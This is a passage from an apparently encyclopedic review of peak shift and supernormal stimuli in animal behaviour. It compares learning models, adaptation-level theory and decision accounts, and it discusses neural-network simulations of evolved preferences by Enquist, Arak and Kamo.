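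If learning starts with all the weights at zero and continues until the bird expects exactly 1 at S+ and 0 at S−, the result is Spence's subtraction with h set to the overlap between S+ and S−, and the whole curve multiplied by 1/(1 − h²). With an overlap curve 15 nanometres wide, the peaks for Hanson's four groups fall at about 539, 542, 547 and 550 nanometres, with heights of about 2.2, 1.3, 1.03 and 1.00. The peaks therefore rise as S− approaches S+, which matches Hanson's birds better than Spence's falling peaks do, though a doubling may be too much. The model still doesn't explain behavioural contrast at S+ itself, because the expectation there settles at 1 with or without an S−.

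This version of the model also predicts that the shift will last, since learning stops once both expectations are correct, but Terrace's pigeons lost their peak shift after long training. Other effects of training history are less of a difficulty. Ghirlanda and Enquist, in *How training and testing histories affect generalization*, report that a simple network model of associative learning reproduces the effect of errorless training on peak shift, the effect of testing without reward, and the tendency of responses to move towards the middle of the test series.

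Blough's elements cannot be seen, and he regretted that they were "hypothetical". In 1998, S. Wills and N. J. Mackintosh avoided this problem by building stimuli out of visible elements, small abstract icons arranged in a square. In *Revisiting peak shift on an artificial dimension*, Livesey and McLaren (2017) describe this approach and a later version in which each pattern has 12 icons. S+ might have one copy of icon B, three of C, four of D, three of E and one of F, while S− has the same numbers of C, D, E, F and G respectively.

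As a rough guide, the value an animal learns for each icon equals its copies in S+ minus its copies in S−. Icon C gets +2, B and D get +1, E and G get −1, and F gets −2. S+ scores 6 when the values of all its icons are added. The next pattern on the side away from S− scores 13 because it has four copies of C and three of B. A pattern two steps beyond that scores only 5, since most of its icons never appeared in training. Full error correction changes these scores but not their order. Pigeons and people both showed the predicted peak shift with patterns of this kind.

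In those experiments the icons changed places from trial to trial. When Oakeshott kept them in fixed places, pigeons responded most to S+, even though the patterns contained the same icons in the same numbers as before. Treating each icon in each place as a separate element would explain this, because the neighbouring pattern would then contain no more of what is peculiar to S+ than S+ does. But the theory gives no rule for choosing the elements in advance, so it can explain both results only after they are known.

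### Overlap in the sense organs

Ghirlanda and Enquist avoid hypothetical elements by starting from the receptors in the eye or ear. They represent a stimulus as a list of activations, one for each receptor, from 0 to 1. The *overlap* of two stimuli is the sum of the products of their activations:

a·b = a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + …

The score of a new stimulus s is its overlap with the rewarded stimulus minus its overlap with the unrewarded one:

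score(s) = s·s+ − s·s−

As before, the score is only a ranking.

Now draw a straight line from s− through s+ and beyond. Every point on it has the form s(x) = s− + x(s+ − s−), with x = 0 at s− and x = 1 at s+. Substituting this into the score gives

score = s−·(s+ − s−) + x‖s+ − s−‖²

The first term is constant along the line. The second is x times a squared length, and the squared length is positive whenever the two stimuli differ. The score therefore rises at a constant rate as x increases, and it keeps rising past s+ until some receptor reaches its limit.

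For example, take two receptors, with s+ = (0.6, 0.4) and s− = (0.4, 0.6). Then s+ scores 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. The stimulus (1, 0), which drives the first receptor fully and the second not at all, scores 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. The stimulus (0, 1) scores −0.20, which is lower than the score of s− and corresponds to the mirror effect that Guttman looked for. Overlap depends on how strongly a stimulus drives the receptors as well as on similarity, which alone could not favour a new stimulus over s+. The overlap of (1, 0) with s+ is 0.60, while the overlap of s+ with itself is 0.52.

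Changing the loudness of a noise moves the stimulus along such a line, because it turns the same receptors up or down together while the surroundings stay constant. This accounts for the rats' rising curves, whichever level brought the reward. Ghirlanda and Enquist also propose a test using two white lights whose brightnesses are swapped between S+ and S−. Making one light brighter and the other dimmer by the same amount should keep increasing the response, even though the total light stays the same.

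Each photoreceptor responds most to one wavelength and less to those on either side. As the wavelength changes, one receptor's activity rises while its neighbour's falls, so the stimulus traces a curve through the space of possible activations. The curve eventually bends back towards zero, where the light no longer stimulates these receptors and the score is also zero. Since the score is positive at s+, it must peak somewhere and then fall.

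With many receptors spaced evenly along the spectrum, the overlap between two wavelengths is a bell curve. The score is then one bell curve minus an equal one, as in Spence's theory with h = 1, so the peaks are those in the second column of the table above. Ghirlanda and Enquist derive these curves from the receptors instead of assuming them. Their model also correctly predicts no shift when S− is silence.

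The model fails when receptors alone describe the stimuli too crudely. For example, lines of equal length at different tilts overlap mostly in a small region near their centres, yet animals generalize among them much as they do among colours. Ghirlanda and Enquist suggest adding cells that combine several neighbouring receptors.

The score also can't represent "respond to A or to B, but not to both together". If the absence of stimulation scores zero and draws no response, the threshold must be above zero, so if A and B each exceed it, their sum does too. Finally, the model ignores the order of training. An animal that first learns that a light brings food, and then gets food for the light and a tone together, responds less to the tone alone than an animal trained only with the pair. The model's predictions depend only on how strongly the animal responds to the training stimuli, not on how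 it came to do so.

### Learning a relation

Spence, Blough, and Ghirlanda and Enquist all assume that an animal learns about the physical properties of S+ and S−. It could instead learn how the two compare, for example that S+ is the greener or the longer. In *adaptation level* theory, which D. R. Thomas developed, the animal compares each stimulus with an average of those it has met. If S+ is the eighth of 11 line angles and S− the tenth, the average during training is 9, and the animal learns to respond to the angle one step below average. The average changes as the animal meets the test stimuli, and the peak of responding moves with it.

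*A step to the left and a jump to the right* reports that students' responses shifted towards the middle of the test range, and uses adaptation-level theory to calculate how large the shift should be. The stimuli averaged 9 over the 32 training trials and 6 over the 66 test trials, so the overall average was (32 × 9 + 66 × 6) / 98 = 6.98. The theory predicts that responses will peak at 5.98 when the eighth stimulus is S+ and at 7.98 when the tenth is S+. The students' means for durations were 6.75 and 9.09, so the predicted shift was too large both times. However, Spence's theory predicts a peak above 10 in the second case, so the paper favours adaptation-level theory.

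The theory also doesn't specify how much training trials should count compared with test trials, so a wrong prediction about the size of the shift is easy to explain away. A simple associative network can also produce a pull towards the middle, so the pull alone is weak evidence that people learn relations.

Better evidence comes from people who can say what the relation is. A person who has learned "bluer goes right" should find very blue stimuli the easiest to sort, so their accuracy should keep rising towards the extremes instead of peaking just beyond the trained colour. In most experiments where people sort simple stimuli into two categories, accuracy does keep rising. Mackintosh remarked that it is not easy to get people to behave like pigeons, rabbits or rats.

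In *Discrimination and Generalization Along a Simple Dimension*, Livesey and McLaren (2009) made the rule hard to find. They asked 32 people to press one key for a slightly yellowish green and another for a slightly bluish one. Unrelated patterns appeared between the colours so that nobody could compare one green directly with the next. By the end of training, people pressed the correct key about two-thirds of the time. The researchers then tested them without feedback on 15 hues, from greenish yellow to greenish blue. In the first third of the test, accuracy peaked three steps beyond the trained colours and declined towards the extremes, but by the last third it no longer declined.

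In a second experiment, 74 people learned a similar discrimination, and after the test the researchers asked them how the two trained colours had differed. The 42 who could describe the difference did best on the most extreme colours throughout the test. The other 32 began with a peak just beyond the trained colours and switched to the rising pattern during the test, presumably because they worked out the rule when they saw the full range of colours. Some of the 42 may also have noticed the difference only during the test, which would make the two groups look more alike than they were during training.

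Wider similarity curves could also make accuracy rise all the way to the extremes, but it is hard to see why one person's curves would widen within a few minutes. *Rule-based generalization and peak shift in the presence of simple relational rules* supports the idea that people learn the rule and the physical features side by side. Its participants sorted groups of coloured circles that differed in both hue and size, with instructions to attend to one of the two. For one group the rule worked on every test trial, and accuracy kept rising. For the other it worked on only half the trials, and the peak shift returned. In a later analysis, this second group's responses peaked or kept rising depending on whether the rule had applied on the previous trial. That comparison was unplanned, so it needs repeating.

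Pigeons behave more like the people without a rule. Hanson's birds pecked much less at 530 nanometres than at 540, although 530 is a clearer case of "shorter than S−". Relational learning may explain much of what people do in these experiments, but it explains the pigeons' peak poorly.

### Choosing under uncertainty

Peak shift may also be a good policy. Lynn (2005) considers predators learning which prey to attack, and notes that their uncertainty comes from inexperience, not an inability to tell prey apart. A bird may see that two prey differ in colour without knowing which colours go with a bad taste. The best threshold for attacking then depends on how each type varies in appearance, how common each type is, and what a correct or mistaken attack is worth.

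Flowers make a simple example. Suppose rewarding flowers vary in colour around 550 nanometres and unrewarding ones around 560, both with a spread of 15, and that the two types are equally common. A bee that meets a flower of a given colour can expect the following:

| Colour (nm) | 560 | 550 | 540 | 530 | 520 | 510 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of reward, two flower types only | 0.44 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
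| Chance of reward, some other objects present | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Average gain, other objects present and mistakes costly | −0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.40 | 0.19 |

If there are only two types of flower, the chance of a reward keeps rising with distance from S−, so the best colour is the most extreme one. Uncertainty about the type therefore explains the direction of the shift but not the peak. A peak appears if the bee might also meet something else, such as a leaf. The second row adds a thin scatter of objects of every colour that give no reward, each wavelength having a tenth as many as there are rewarding flowers at 550 nanometres. The best colour is then about 532 nanometres. In the third row, the loss from visiting an unrewarding flower equals the gain from visiting a rewarding one, while visiting the other objects brings no loss, and the best colour shifts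 further, to about 526 nanometres.

Lynn, Cnaani and Papaj (2005), in *Peak Shift Discrimination Learning as a Mechanism of Signal Evolution*, tested this approach with bumblebees foraging among artificial flowers, in which one type mimicked another. They changed how common the flowers were, how their colours varied and how much reward they held. In response, the bees preferred novel colours that made a mistake less likely, even though flowers of those colours were rarer than the average rewarding flower. Costs may matter more than rewards in such decisions, as *Bees attend primarily to costs, not benefits* concludes for bees avoiding flowers that mimic rewarding ones.

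These results don't rule out the learning theories, because in Blough's model more frequent or larger rewards also change the weights and so can move the peak. A decision account describes what a well-adapted bee should do, and error correction may be how the bee approximates this. We could distinguish the two if the peak moved after a change in the penalty for mistakes but before any further training, for instance just after the bee had learned that a mistake now meant a bitter drink.

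### Where the predictions disagree

The theories differ most clearly over what happens when S+ and S− are close together. With equal curves of fixed width, a closer S− gives a larger shift, whereas adaptation level theory predicts a smaller one. If the test colours average 550 nm, as they would in a test centred on S+, and the animal's adaptation level adjusts fully to that average, the peaks for Hanson's four groups should fall at 547.5, 545, 540 and 530 nm. If Gray is right that the peaks were all at 540 nm, Hanson's data fit neither prediction well.

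Baddeley, Osorio and Jones (2007), in *Generalization of color by chickens*, trained young chicks on either a fine colour discrimination or a coarse one, and the peak shift was smaller after the fine one. Similarly, Strang and Muth's bumblebees lost their weak peak shift when S+ moved closer to S−.

Baddeley and colleagues propose that experience sets the scale of a "perceptual ruler". They do not conclude that chicks learn relations. A chick that has learned that small colour differences matter should treat a slightly different colour as less likely to mean the same thing. They found a similar effect for colours that differed in a direction unrelated to the trained difference, and further experience quickly changed how the chicks generalized. They show that the results are consistent with Bayesian inference, in which an animal combines what it already expects with what it has just seen.

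This idea can be combined with Spence's subtraction. If both curves are equally high and always as wide as the gap between S+ and S−, the shift is always about 0.54 times the gap. An S− 5 nanometres away then gives a shift of less than 3 nanometres, and one 20 nanometres away gives nearly 11. The chick result therefore counts against curves of fixed width and equal height, but not against subtraction in general. Baddeley and colleagues' explanation could be wrong in detail, since a weaker S− curve can also reduce the shift at close range.

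The timing of the shift is a better test of adaptation level theory. The average can't move until the learner has seen some test stimuli, so the shift should be absent at the start of a test and grow as it goes on. Livesey and McLaren's participants showed the reverse pattern, with the clearest peak in the first third of the test. Their test range was also centred on the trained colours, so the average should have moved little. A pigeon could be tested with a single choice between S+ and a colour just beyond it, immediately after training. A preference for the new colour on that first choice could not come from a changing average, but it would not show whether the bird was subtracting curves, correcting errors or avoiding a risk.

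## Are supernormal preference and peak shift the same thing?

Psychologists developed their theories of peak shift to explain the behaviour of trained pigeons, rats and people. If the same theories explain why oystercatchers choose giant eggs, then ethologists and psychologists have found one effect and given it two names. According to Derenne et al., Staddon (1975), in *A Note on the Evolutionary Significance of "Supernormal" Stimuli*, already used peak shift to explain supernormal preferences. Ghirlanda and Enquist made the fullest case for this in their work of 1999 and 2003. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

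1. Animals generalize from familiar stimuli to new ones in much the same way whether the response is learned or inherited.
2. In learned responses, the peak moves away from S+ when an S− lies close by on one side.
3. An animal's ancestors also met some things that were worth responding to and similar things that were not.
4. So the process that moves a pigeon's peak can also make a bird prefer an egg that none of its kind could lay.

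The claim that supernormal preference and peak shift are the same thing is about their causes, because their definitions differ. A supernormal stimulus has to draw a stronger response than a natural object, while a peak shift is a displacement of the peak response away from a training stimulus.

### What the 2003 review found

In *A century of generalization*, Ghirlanda and Enquist found similar generalization gradients across animal groups and senses, in learned and inherited responses, and whether the animal was feeding, drinking or orienting itself. They found no difference in principle between supernormal preference and peak shift.

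They also found that bell curves fit many gradients better than the exponential curves other theorists had often proposed, which come to a sharp point at the familiar stimulus. The shape matters because subtracting one exponential curve from another doesn't produce a peak shift. Take S+ at 550 nanometres, S− at 560 and a width of 15, as in the earlier example of Spence's theory. With exponential curves of equal height, the response is 0.49 at 550 and 0.25 at 540, so the peak stays at S+. Below 550, both curves fall by the same proportion with every step away from S−, and so does the difference between them. A bell curve is nearly flat at the top and steeper further out, so a small step from S+ away from S− lowers the S− curve more than the S+ curve. If subtraction explains supernormal preferences too, inherited gradients must also have rounded tops.

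The failure to find a difference between supernormal preference and peak shift is limited evidence that they are the same, because there are less data on inherited responses than on learned ones. Hanson tested his pigeons with 13 colours, whereas Koehler and Zagarus offered their plovers one kind of dummy. Comparing one dummy with one egg can't show whether the response peaks just beyond the egg or keeps rising.

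Learned and inherited gradients might also look alike because they depend on the same sensory systems. Ducklings raised under light of a single wavelength, 589 nanometres, showed a peak shift when they later learned to respond to that colour but not to 570 or 610 nanometres, as did ducklings raised in white light. The birds therefore did not need early experience of many colours to generalize among them. An inherited response could use the same sensory systems even if a different process had set its peak. Ghirlanda and Enquist leave two explanations open. General properties of nervous systems may produce the similar gradients, or there may be only a few good ways for evolution to deal with novelty, in which case the mechanisms could differ.

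### More stimulation or a different pattern

The review found that gradients differ depending on how a change in the stimulus affects the sense organs. Suppose a familiar stimulus activates three receptors at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. A more intense version might activate them at 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, which raises the total from 0.8 to 1.2. Another stimulus might activate them at 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2, which changes the pattern but leaves the total at 0.8.

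The response peaks near the familiar stimulus along a *rearrangement dimension*, and rearranging the stimulus doesn't strengthen it much. Along an *intensity dimension*, the response often keeps rising, and some changes strengthen it considerably. Ghirlanda (2002) argues that this difference already exists in the sense organs, and that models of generalization cannot reproduce it if they describe stimuli too abstractly.

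This undercuts an obvious reason for thinking that supernormal preference and peak shift are different. Oystercatchers chose an egg about two and a half times as long as their own, while Hanson's pigeons moved their peak by about 10 nanometres, and Lynn and colleagues describe peak shift as a "directional, but limited" preference. But ethologists often varied size, darkness or speed, and the best-known peak-shift experiments varied wavelength. The effects look more alike once the dimensions match:

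| | Intensity dimension | Rearrangement dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Learned response | Rats responded more and more to noise levels beyond the rewarded one | Pigeons pecked most at a colour just beyond S+ |
| Largely inherited response | Male graylings pursued the darkest dummy females most | Herring gulls retrieved green dummy eggs most readily |

The entry for gull eggs is the weakest, because nobody knows how much the green paint differed from the colour of a real egg, and every adult gull has had some experience of eggs. Gull chicks fit the rearrangement pattern worse, since they are drawn to both red and blue, and blue is very different from the colour of a parent's bill.

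The two kinds of dimension are also less distinct than they appear in the table. In one experiment, pigeons learned to respond to one brightness of light and not to another. Six birds then saw only three brightnesses beyond S+, and two of these birds responded most to the most extreme one. Six other birds saw a wider range, and all of them responded most to a brightness short of the extreme. A response curve that seems to rise without limit may therefore have a peak beyond the range tested.

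Tone pitch is easy to classify because different frequencies activate different cells in the ear, so changing the pitch rearranges the stimulation. As expected, pigeons' responses peaked near the rewarded tone.

Egg colour can change by rearrangement or in intensity. Changing the hue is a rearrangement, so a preference among hues should peak fairly near the natural colour. Lightness is an intensity, and gulls mostly preferred lighter greys. Stronger speckling makes some parts of the egg darker and others lighter, which may leave total stimulation unchanged. Ghirlanda and Enquist's overlap model still predicts that the response keeps rising with contrast, because each receptor's activation moves further in the direction that already distinguishes the egg from the nest.

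Egg size is harder to classify. A larger egg covers more receptors, which resembles an increase in intensity, but it doesn't increase the activity of the receptors that a normal egg already covers. The overlap score suggests one way a preference for large eggs could arise. Suppose that an egg covers three receptors in a row from a distance and five close up, that the bird sees both views equally often, and that the background counts as zero. The average view then has a value of 1 at the middle three receptors and 0.5 at the two beside them. From a distance, a real egg scores 3 against this average, while larger dummies that cover five or seven receptors both score 4.

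So the preference should rise with size and then level off when an egg looks about as large as a normal egg seen close up. Herring gulls were more willing to retrieve larger eggs, up to twice the normal length, which would fit if gulls often see eggs from half the distance at which they make their choice. The explanation fails if gulls allow for distance when they judge size, as many animals probably do.

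### What plays the part of S−?

A pigeon in a peak-shift experiment has encountered its S−, but a gull chick hatched in an incubator has encountered neither its parents nor anything it had to tell apart from them. Ghirlanda and Enquist reply that an animal can acquire its responses through its own experience or through that of its species. On this view, the chick's S− is whatever its ancestors fared worse for pecking.

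But we have no record of what those ancestors pecked, so a suitable S− is easy to invent afterwards. An S− less red than the bill would explain the chicks' preference for red, and a redder one would have explained a preference for yellow. Because this explanation could fit any preference, it needs independent evidence of what the S− was.

The lack of a similar-looking S− is a serious objection to the peak-shift account of chicks' preferences for particular hues, but much less so for preferences involving size, brightness or contrast. Using silence as the S− didn't shift the pitch that pigeons responded to most. But silence is at the quiet end of the loudness scale, so the overlap model predicts that an animal that responds to a tone and not to silence will respond even more to a louder tone. Similarly, bare ground, which the ancestors of every ground-nesting bird often encountered, could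 serve as the S− for a bird's response to an egg's contrast.

Young male zebra finches learn what a mate looks like from their parents, whose beaks differ in colour. Ghirlanda and Enquist cite a finding by D. R. Vos that males preferred a beak colour shifted from their mother's, in the direction away from their father's. This looks like a peak shift with the mother as S+ and the father as S−. Ten Cate and Verzijden (2006), in *Sexual imprinting can induce sexual preferences for exaggerated parental traits*, tested the idea experimentally and concluded that such early learning can produce a preference for exaggerated traits. The natural S− is known in this case, but the preference is learned, so the case falls between laboratory training and inherited preferences.

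Other uses of "peak shift" are too broad. *Structural Imbalance Promotes Behavior Analogous to Aesthetic Preference in Domestic Chicks* reports that chicks pecked more at misaligned prey-like patterns, which they had never seen before, and suggests that this may be a peak shift. If an inherited liking for irregular shapes counts as a peak shift without any S−, then the claim that supernormal preferences are peak shifts is true by definition and explains nothing.

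*Structural manipulations of a shelter resource reveal underlying preference functions* suggests that a preference for exaggeration can also evolve if choosing slightly exaggerated objects does more good than choosing overly exaggerated ones does harm. For example, a fish may lose its eggs if it chooses too small a shell but lose little if it chooses one that is too large. In that case, fish that lean towards large shells do better than fish that aim for the average. This resembles the account of peak shift as a sensible choice under uncertainty. But the fish may have been right to prefer a larger shell all along, whereas Hanson's pigeons never got food at 540 nanometres.

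### Features the natural object lacks

Some supernormal stimuli have a feature the natural object lacks, such as the white stripes on the rod that gull chicks peck at. Ross-Smith gives two other examples. Female least auklets, which are small seabirds, prefer males with crests like those of some related species, although their own males have none. Females of the frog *Physalaemus coloradorum* prefer a mating call with an added suffix that their own males never produce.

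Ross-Smith cites an argument by Rowe and Skelhorn that peak shift can affect the evolution of signals only by modifying traits that already exist, whereas supernormal preference can also explain new ones. The overlap model supports this argument, even though it describes every stimulus as a pattern of receptor activity and has no separate category for new features. Its score weights each receptor in proportion to the difference between its activity in S+ and in S−. Suppose S+ is (0.6, 0.4, 0.1) and S− is (0.4, 0.6, 0.1). The third receptor is equally active in both, so it has a weight of zero, and raising its activity from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves the score unchanged. An animal with this rule would be indifferent to a truly new feature.

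A defender of the identity claim can answer that these features are not new. A suffix makes a call longer, a crest makes a head larger, and stripes add contrast, so each feature increases a quantity that the natural object already has. If so, another sound of the same loudness and length should attract the frogs about as well as the suffix does, and extra plumage of the same size elsewhere on the head should work about as well as a crest. If only the particular feature works, the preference must have some other source, such as a response that evolved for finding food.

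### How much learning changes the preference

Ross-Smith calls the distinction between supernormality and peak shift "perhaps artificial". Following ten Cate and Rowe's *Biases in signal evolution*, she places the two on a continuum based on how much experience can change the preference. *Endless forms of sexual selection* similarly shows plasticity increasing from the sense organs to higher levels of processing in the brain. Lynch, in *Understanding receiver biases in reproductive contexts*, notes that sensory biases are also quite plastic, so fixed senses and flexible learning can't be sharply separated.

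This kind of continuum doesn't settle whether the two effects have the same cause, since one process could produce both lasting and changeable preferences. The order of training is a problem for a strict claim that the effects are the same, because Ghirlanda and Enquist's model ignores it. What an animal learns first can limit what it learns later, as with the light and the tone, and Ghirlanda and Enquist cite the same effect in newly hatched junglefowl learning to recognise a parent.

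Evolution may work in a similar way. If a bird's ancestors already recognised eggs well enough by shape, there was little selection for them to use colour too. Two species could then respond equally well to their own eggs and equally poorly to stones, yet differ in how they respond to a strange egg.

Another difficulty is that Terrace's pigeons tended to lose their peak shift with long training, while gulls still prefer supernormal eggs after many generations of incubating real ones. Perhaps selection on gulls has been too weak to remove the preference, or the pigeons may have learned something that has no counterpart in evolution.

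### Changing the inherited S−

The egg preferences of ringed plovers offer a fairly easy test. Ghirlanda and Enquist treat the real egg as S+ and the nest background as S−. Their model predicts that a plover will prefer the real egg to a plain egg the colour of the nest, and that plain egg to a dark one with light speckles. If plovers simply like contrast, they should choose the dark egg with light speckles over the plain one. The test would not show whether the plovers inherited the S− or learned it, because an adult plover has seen its own nest.

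To separate inheritance from learning, researchers would have to control what an animal's ancestors met. They could breed several populations of an insect that lays its eggs on coloured surfaces, and destroy any eggs not laid on a 550-nanometre green. Besides the green, one set of populations would have surfaces at 530 nanometres, a second would have surfaces at 570, and a third would have only grey ones. After many generations, they would raise the young without the green or the alternative colour, and then let them choose among a wide range of colours.

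If inherited S− stimuli work like trained ones, the first set should prefer a wavelength above 550 nm and the second set one below it, while the third should stay close to 550 nm. If the preference comes from a quirk of the insect's visual system, all three should shift in the same direction. The researchers would need to measure the insects' preferences before the experiment, in case they already favour some colours. They would also need several populations of each kind, because preferences in a small population can drift by chance.

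## Neural network models of exaggerated preference

An experiment on insects would take years, but a computer can evolve recognition rules much faster, and the experimenter knows every image that shaped them. Magnus Enquist and Anthony Arak did this with simulated female birds in *Selection of exaggerated male traits by female aesthetic senses* (1993). They concluded that any rule for recognising a signal will inevitably favour some forms of the signal that the animal has never encountered.

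Their rules were artificial neural networks, which are sets of simple calculating units, or cells, with connections between them. Each connection has a *weight*, a number that multiplies whatever passes along it. In a *feedforward* network everything passes in one direction, from the input cells that receive the image, through a layer of "hidden" cells, to an output cell whose activity is the response. Kamo (2000), in *Neural Network Models in Evolutionary Ecology*, gives the formula for one cell as

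output = 1 / (1 + e^−a(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … − h))

where each x is an input to the cell, each w is the weight on that input, h is a threshold, and a sets how abruptly the output rises as the total passes the threshold. The output lies between 0 and 1 and can stand for the probability that the cell responds.

Hidden cells let a network respond to arrangements as well as amounts. The receptor overlap model could not represent the rule "respond to A or to B, but not to both together". A network can if one hidden cell responds to either feature and another, with a negative connection to the output, responds only when both are present.

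A network's weights start as random numbers, so its responses are arbitrary before training. It can be trained by error correction, as in Blough's model, with back propagation extending the correction to the hidden cells. Enquist and Arak instead used selection, changing the weights at random and keeping the networks that did better, so the rule evolved as an inherited rule would.

### Birds with long and short tails

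The simulated female was a network that received a grid of six by six squares as input. It had one input cell for each square, ten hidden cells and one output cell, with 370 weights in total. It had to accept a bird-like pattern with a tail two squares long, which represented a male of the female's own species. It had to reject random scatters of black squares and a pattern with a tail one square long, which represented another species.

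The 1993 paper left out much of the procedure. Kamo, with Takuya Kubo and Yoh Iwasa, built a version of it and published the steps in 1998:

1. Start with 20 networks that have random weights.
2. Show each network 150 images: 50 of its own species, 50 of the other species and 50 random ones. Vary the position and orientation of the birds.
3. Give a network a point each time it accepts its own species, and take one away each time it accepts anything else.
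4. Discard the ten networks with the lowest scores and make two copies of each of the others.
5. Change about one weight in ten by a small random amount.
6. Repeat from step 2 for 10,000 generations.

Kamo counts 48 ways to place the long-tailed bird on the grid and 16 ways to place the short-tailed one. These counts are consistent with the short-tailed bird being a plus sign of five black squares, which looks the same after every quarter turn, and the long-tailed bird being the same plus sign with one arm a square longer.

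Enquist and Arak's trained networks responded more strongly to longer tails, even tails longer than any in the training set. A three-square tail was therefore a supernormal stimulus for them, and their response peaked beyond the trained pattern, as in peak shift.

A network can produce this result simply by counting black squares, with every weight equal to 1 and a threshold of 5.5. It can tell the two birds apart anywhere on the grid because one has five squares and the other has six. A bird with a three-square tail has seven, so it scores higher than either, although selection never rewarded a response to it. The table applies the formula above to this invented network, first with a gentle rise at the threshold (a = 3) and then with a steep one (a = 8).

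| Tail length | Black squares | Chance of acceptance, gentle rise | Chance of acceptance, steep rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 6 | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 7 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The gentle rise resembles a network partway through training. With it, the response probability is 17 percentage points higher for the longest tail than for the correct one. With the steep rise, the difference is less than 2 points, because the probability for the correct tail is already close to 1. A network that discriminates almost perfectly can therefore show almost no supernormal response, even if its internal total keeps rising with every added square.

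### Hidden preferences

A *hidden preference* is a preference for a form the animal has never met, and it shows only when that form appears. Arak and Enquist made the general case for hidden preferences in *Hidden preferences and the evolution of signals* (1993), where they trained networks to tell apart flowers with different petal lengths and again found a bias.

They argue that the training examples constrain a network's response to only a small fraction of possible images. A grid of 36 black or white squares can show about 69 billion different images, and Kamo's main training set contains 84 of them. Selection fixes the response to those 84 and, through generalization, to similar images. It does not limit the response to most of the others, so it would be surprising if none of them drew a stronger response than the correct bird.

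The existence of hidden preferences is hard to dispute, but it isn't enough to explain long tails. A hidden preference can explain an ornament only if it consistently favors change in one direction, such as greater length, and if the preferred form is close enough to the present signal for a mutation to produce it. For example, if a network responds most strongly to one particular scatter of black squares, no male bird could exploit that preference.

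### A rerun without the bias

Kamo's team used the same architecture and the same birds but did not find the bias. The trained networks accepted their own species 98.1% of the time and the other species 2.6% of the time. They also accepted the three-square tail often, but significantly less often than the two-square tail. The team then tested intermediate tail lengths by making the last square grey, and the response still peaked at exactly two squares.

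They also varied the random images that the networks had to reject:

| Random images to reject | Result |
|---|---|
| The same 20 throughout, with 5 to 8 black squares | The correct bird drew the strongest response |
| The same 20 throughout, with 5 black squares | Much the same |
| The same 20 throughout, with 2 black squares | A bird with two longer wings did about as well as the correct one |
| New ones in every generation | Networks accepted the correct bird every time, but also about 20% of the other species and 60% of the random images |
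| None | The correct bird still came first, but networks accepted unfamiliar patterns more often |

The ceiling on probabilities can't explain the main result, because it would make the two longest tails tie, and the three-square tail did worse. Kamo's networks were therefore using a more exact rule than counting squares. But if the birds did have five and six squares, counting would have worked perfectly in three of the five versions: those with two-square random images, five-square random images and no random images. The training images allowed both kinds of rule, and selection under Kamo's procedure produced the more exact one.

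Kamo suggests several reasons why Enquist and Arak's networks might have behaved differently. Enquist and Arak may have stopped training too early, which would leave more room for exaggeration. Their selection method may have been less efficient, or their random images may have been too easy to reject. Alternatively, Kamo's own networks might have trained for so long that they generalized less. To check this, the team withheld a few placements of the birds from training. The networks accepted the withheld placements of the correct bird more often as training went on, so generalization was not declining.

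Kamo calls the 1993 result "completely wrong", which is a stronger claim than the rerun supports. The 1993 paper describes only part of its procedure, so nobody can be sure that the rerun repeated it. But the rerun shows that a network of this kind can learn the task without favouring longer tails, which refutes the claim that the bias is inevitable.

### When the signal evolves too

In a simulation of signal evolution, both the signal and the network mutate, and the version of the signal that draws the stronger response survives. Down To Earth, an Indian magazine that covered the 1993 paper, reports that tails lengthened even when this threatened the male's survival.

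The counting network shows how long tails might become. Suppose each extra square carries a penalty of 0.03 for the male, on the same scale as his chance of acceptance, and the network uses the gentle curve. Adding a seventh square raises his chance by 0.17, so longer tails spread. An eighth would raise it by only 0.01, less than the penalty, so tails stop lengthening at seven squares.

Now suppose that each generation of females learns afresh and sets its threshold midway between the other species, still at five squares, and the current males. When males have seven squares, the threshold is 6, and an eighth square adds 0.045, which outweighs the drawback of a longer tail. When they have eight, the threshold is 6.5, and a ninth square adds only 0.01, which is too little, so the lengthening stops. Relearning makes the tail one square longer because the threshold rises as tails lengthen, so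 another square can still benefit the male.

Kamo's thesis simulates a similar contrast, comparing networks that start fresh each generation with networks that are inherited. In the first case, a new network is trained to prefer the current signal and is then presented with that signal and a mutant. The next generation inherits the more successful signal but not the network. Signals became more exaggerated this way than when the networks were inherited too.

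In *The evolution of signal form*, Kamo, Ghirlanda and Enquist (2003) argue that receiver biases can promote costly exaggeration, and they explore when learned recognition leads to more of it than inherited recognition. They also argue against the explanation that costly signals evolve because receivers learn them faster. Faster learning can drive this only if the senders are related or if the same sender and receiver meet repeatedly. Otherwise, one male would presumably produce the costly signal while an unrelated male benefited from what the receiver had learned.

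A bias that evolved for one purpose might also affect other behavior. Down To Earth gives the example of a preference in females that began with warning signals from predators and later affected their choice of mates. Fuller (2009), in *A Test of the Critical Assumption of the Sensory Bias Model*, simulated networks under selection for both foraging and mating preferences. Selection on foraging alone changed mating preferences, but the changes were small and inconsistent, and they did not stop the two kinds of preference from evolving together in other ways. In these networks, a female's food preferences would be a poor predictor of her mating preferences.

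### Symmetry

Enquist and Arak's next paper, *Symmetry, beauty and evolution* (1994), applied the method to patterns instead of sizes. The signal was a five-by-five square of coloured cells, and the network had to distinguish it from other patterns in any position or orientation. The signal and the network mutated in turn. The signals that evolved were brighter than random ones and had marked symmetries.

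Each signal appeared to the network in nine positions and four orientations, or 36 views. A pattern that looks the same after every quarter turn has only nine different views, so it is easier to recognise. Enquist and Arak proposed that symmetry in nature might be a by-product of the need to recognise things from any angle. Down To Earth's *Body balance* (1995) reports that Rufus Johnstone at Cambridge had independently reached a similar conclusion with networks that modelled females choosing mates.

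N. D. Cook asked in *Nature* in 1995 whether such results were artefacts, and both teams replied. Seth Bullock and Dave Cliff, computer scientists at Sussex, then reproduced the symmetrical signals in *The Role of 'Hidden Preferences' in the Artificial Co-evolution of Symmetrical Signals*. When they presented the signals at 16 angles, 22.5 degrees apart, instead of four, the complex patterns disappeared and the signals evolved towards a single bold colour. Even signals that started with mirror symmetry lost it.

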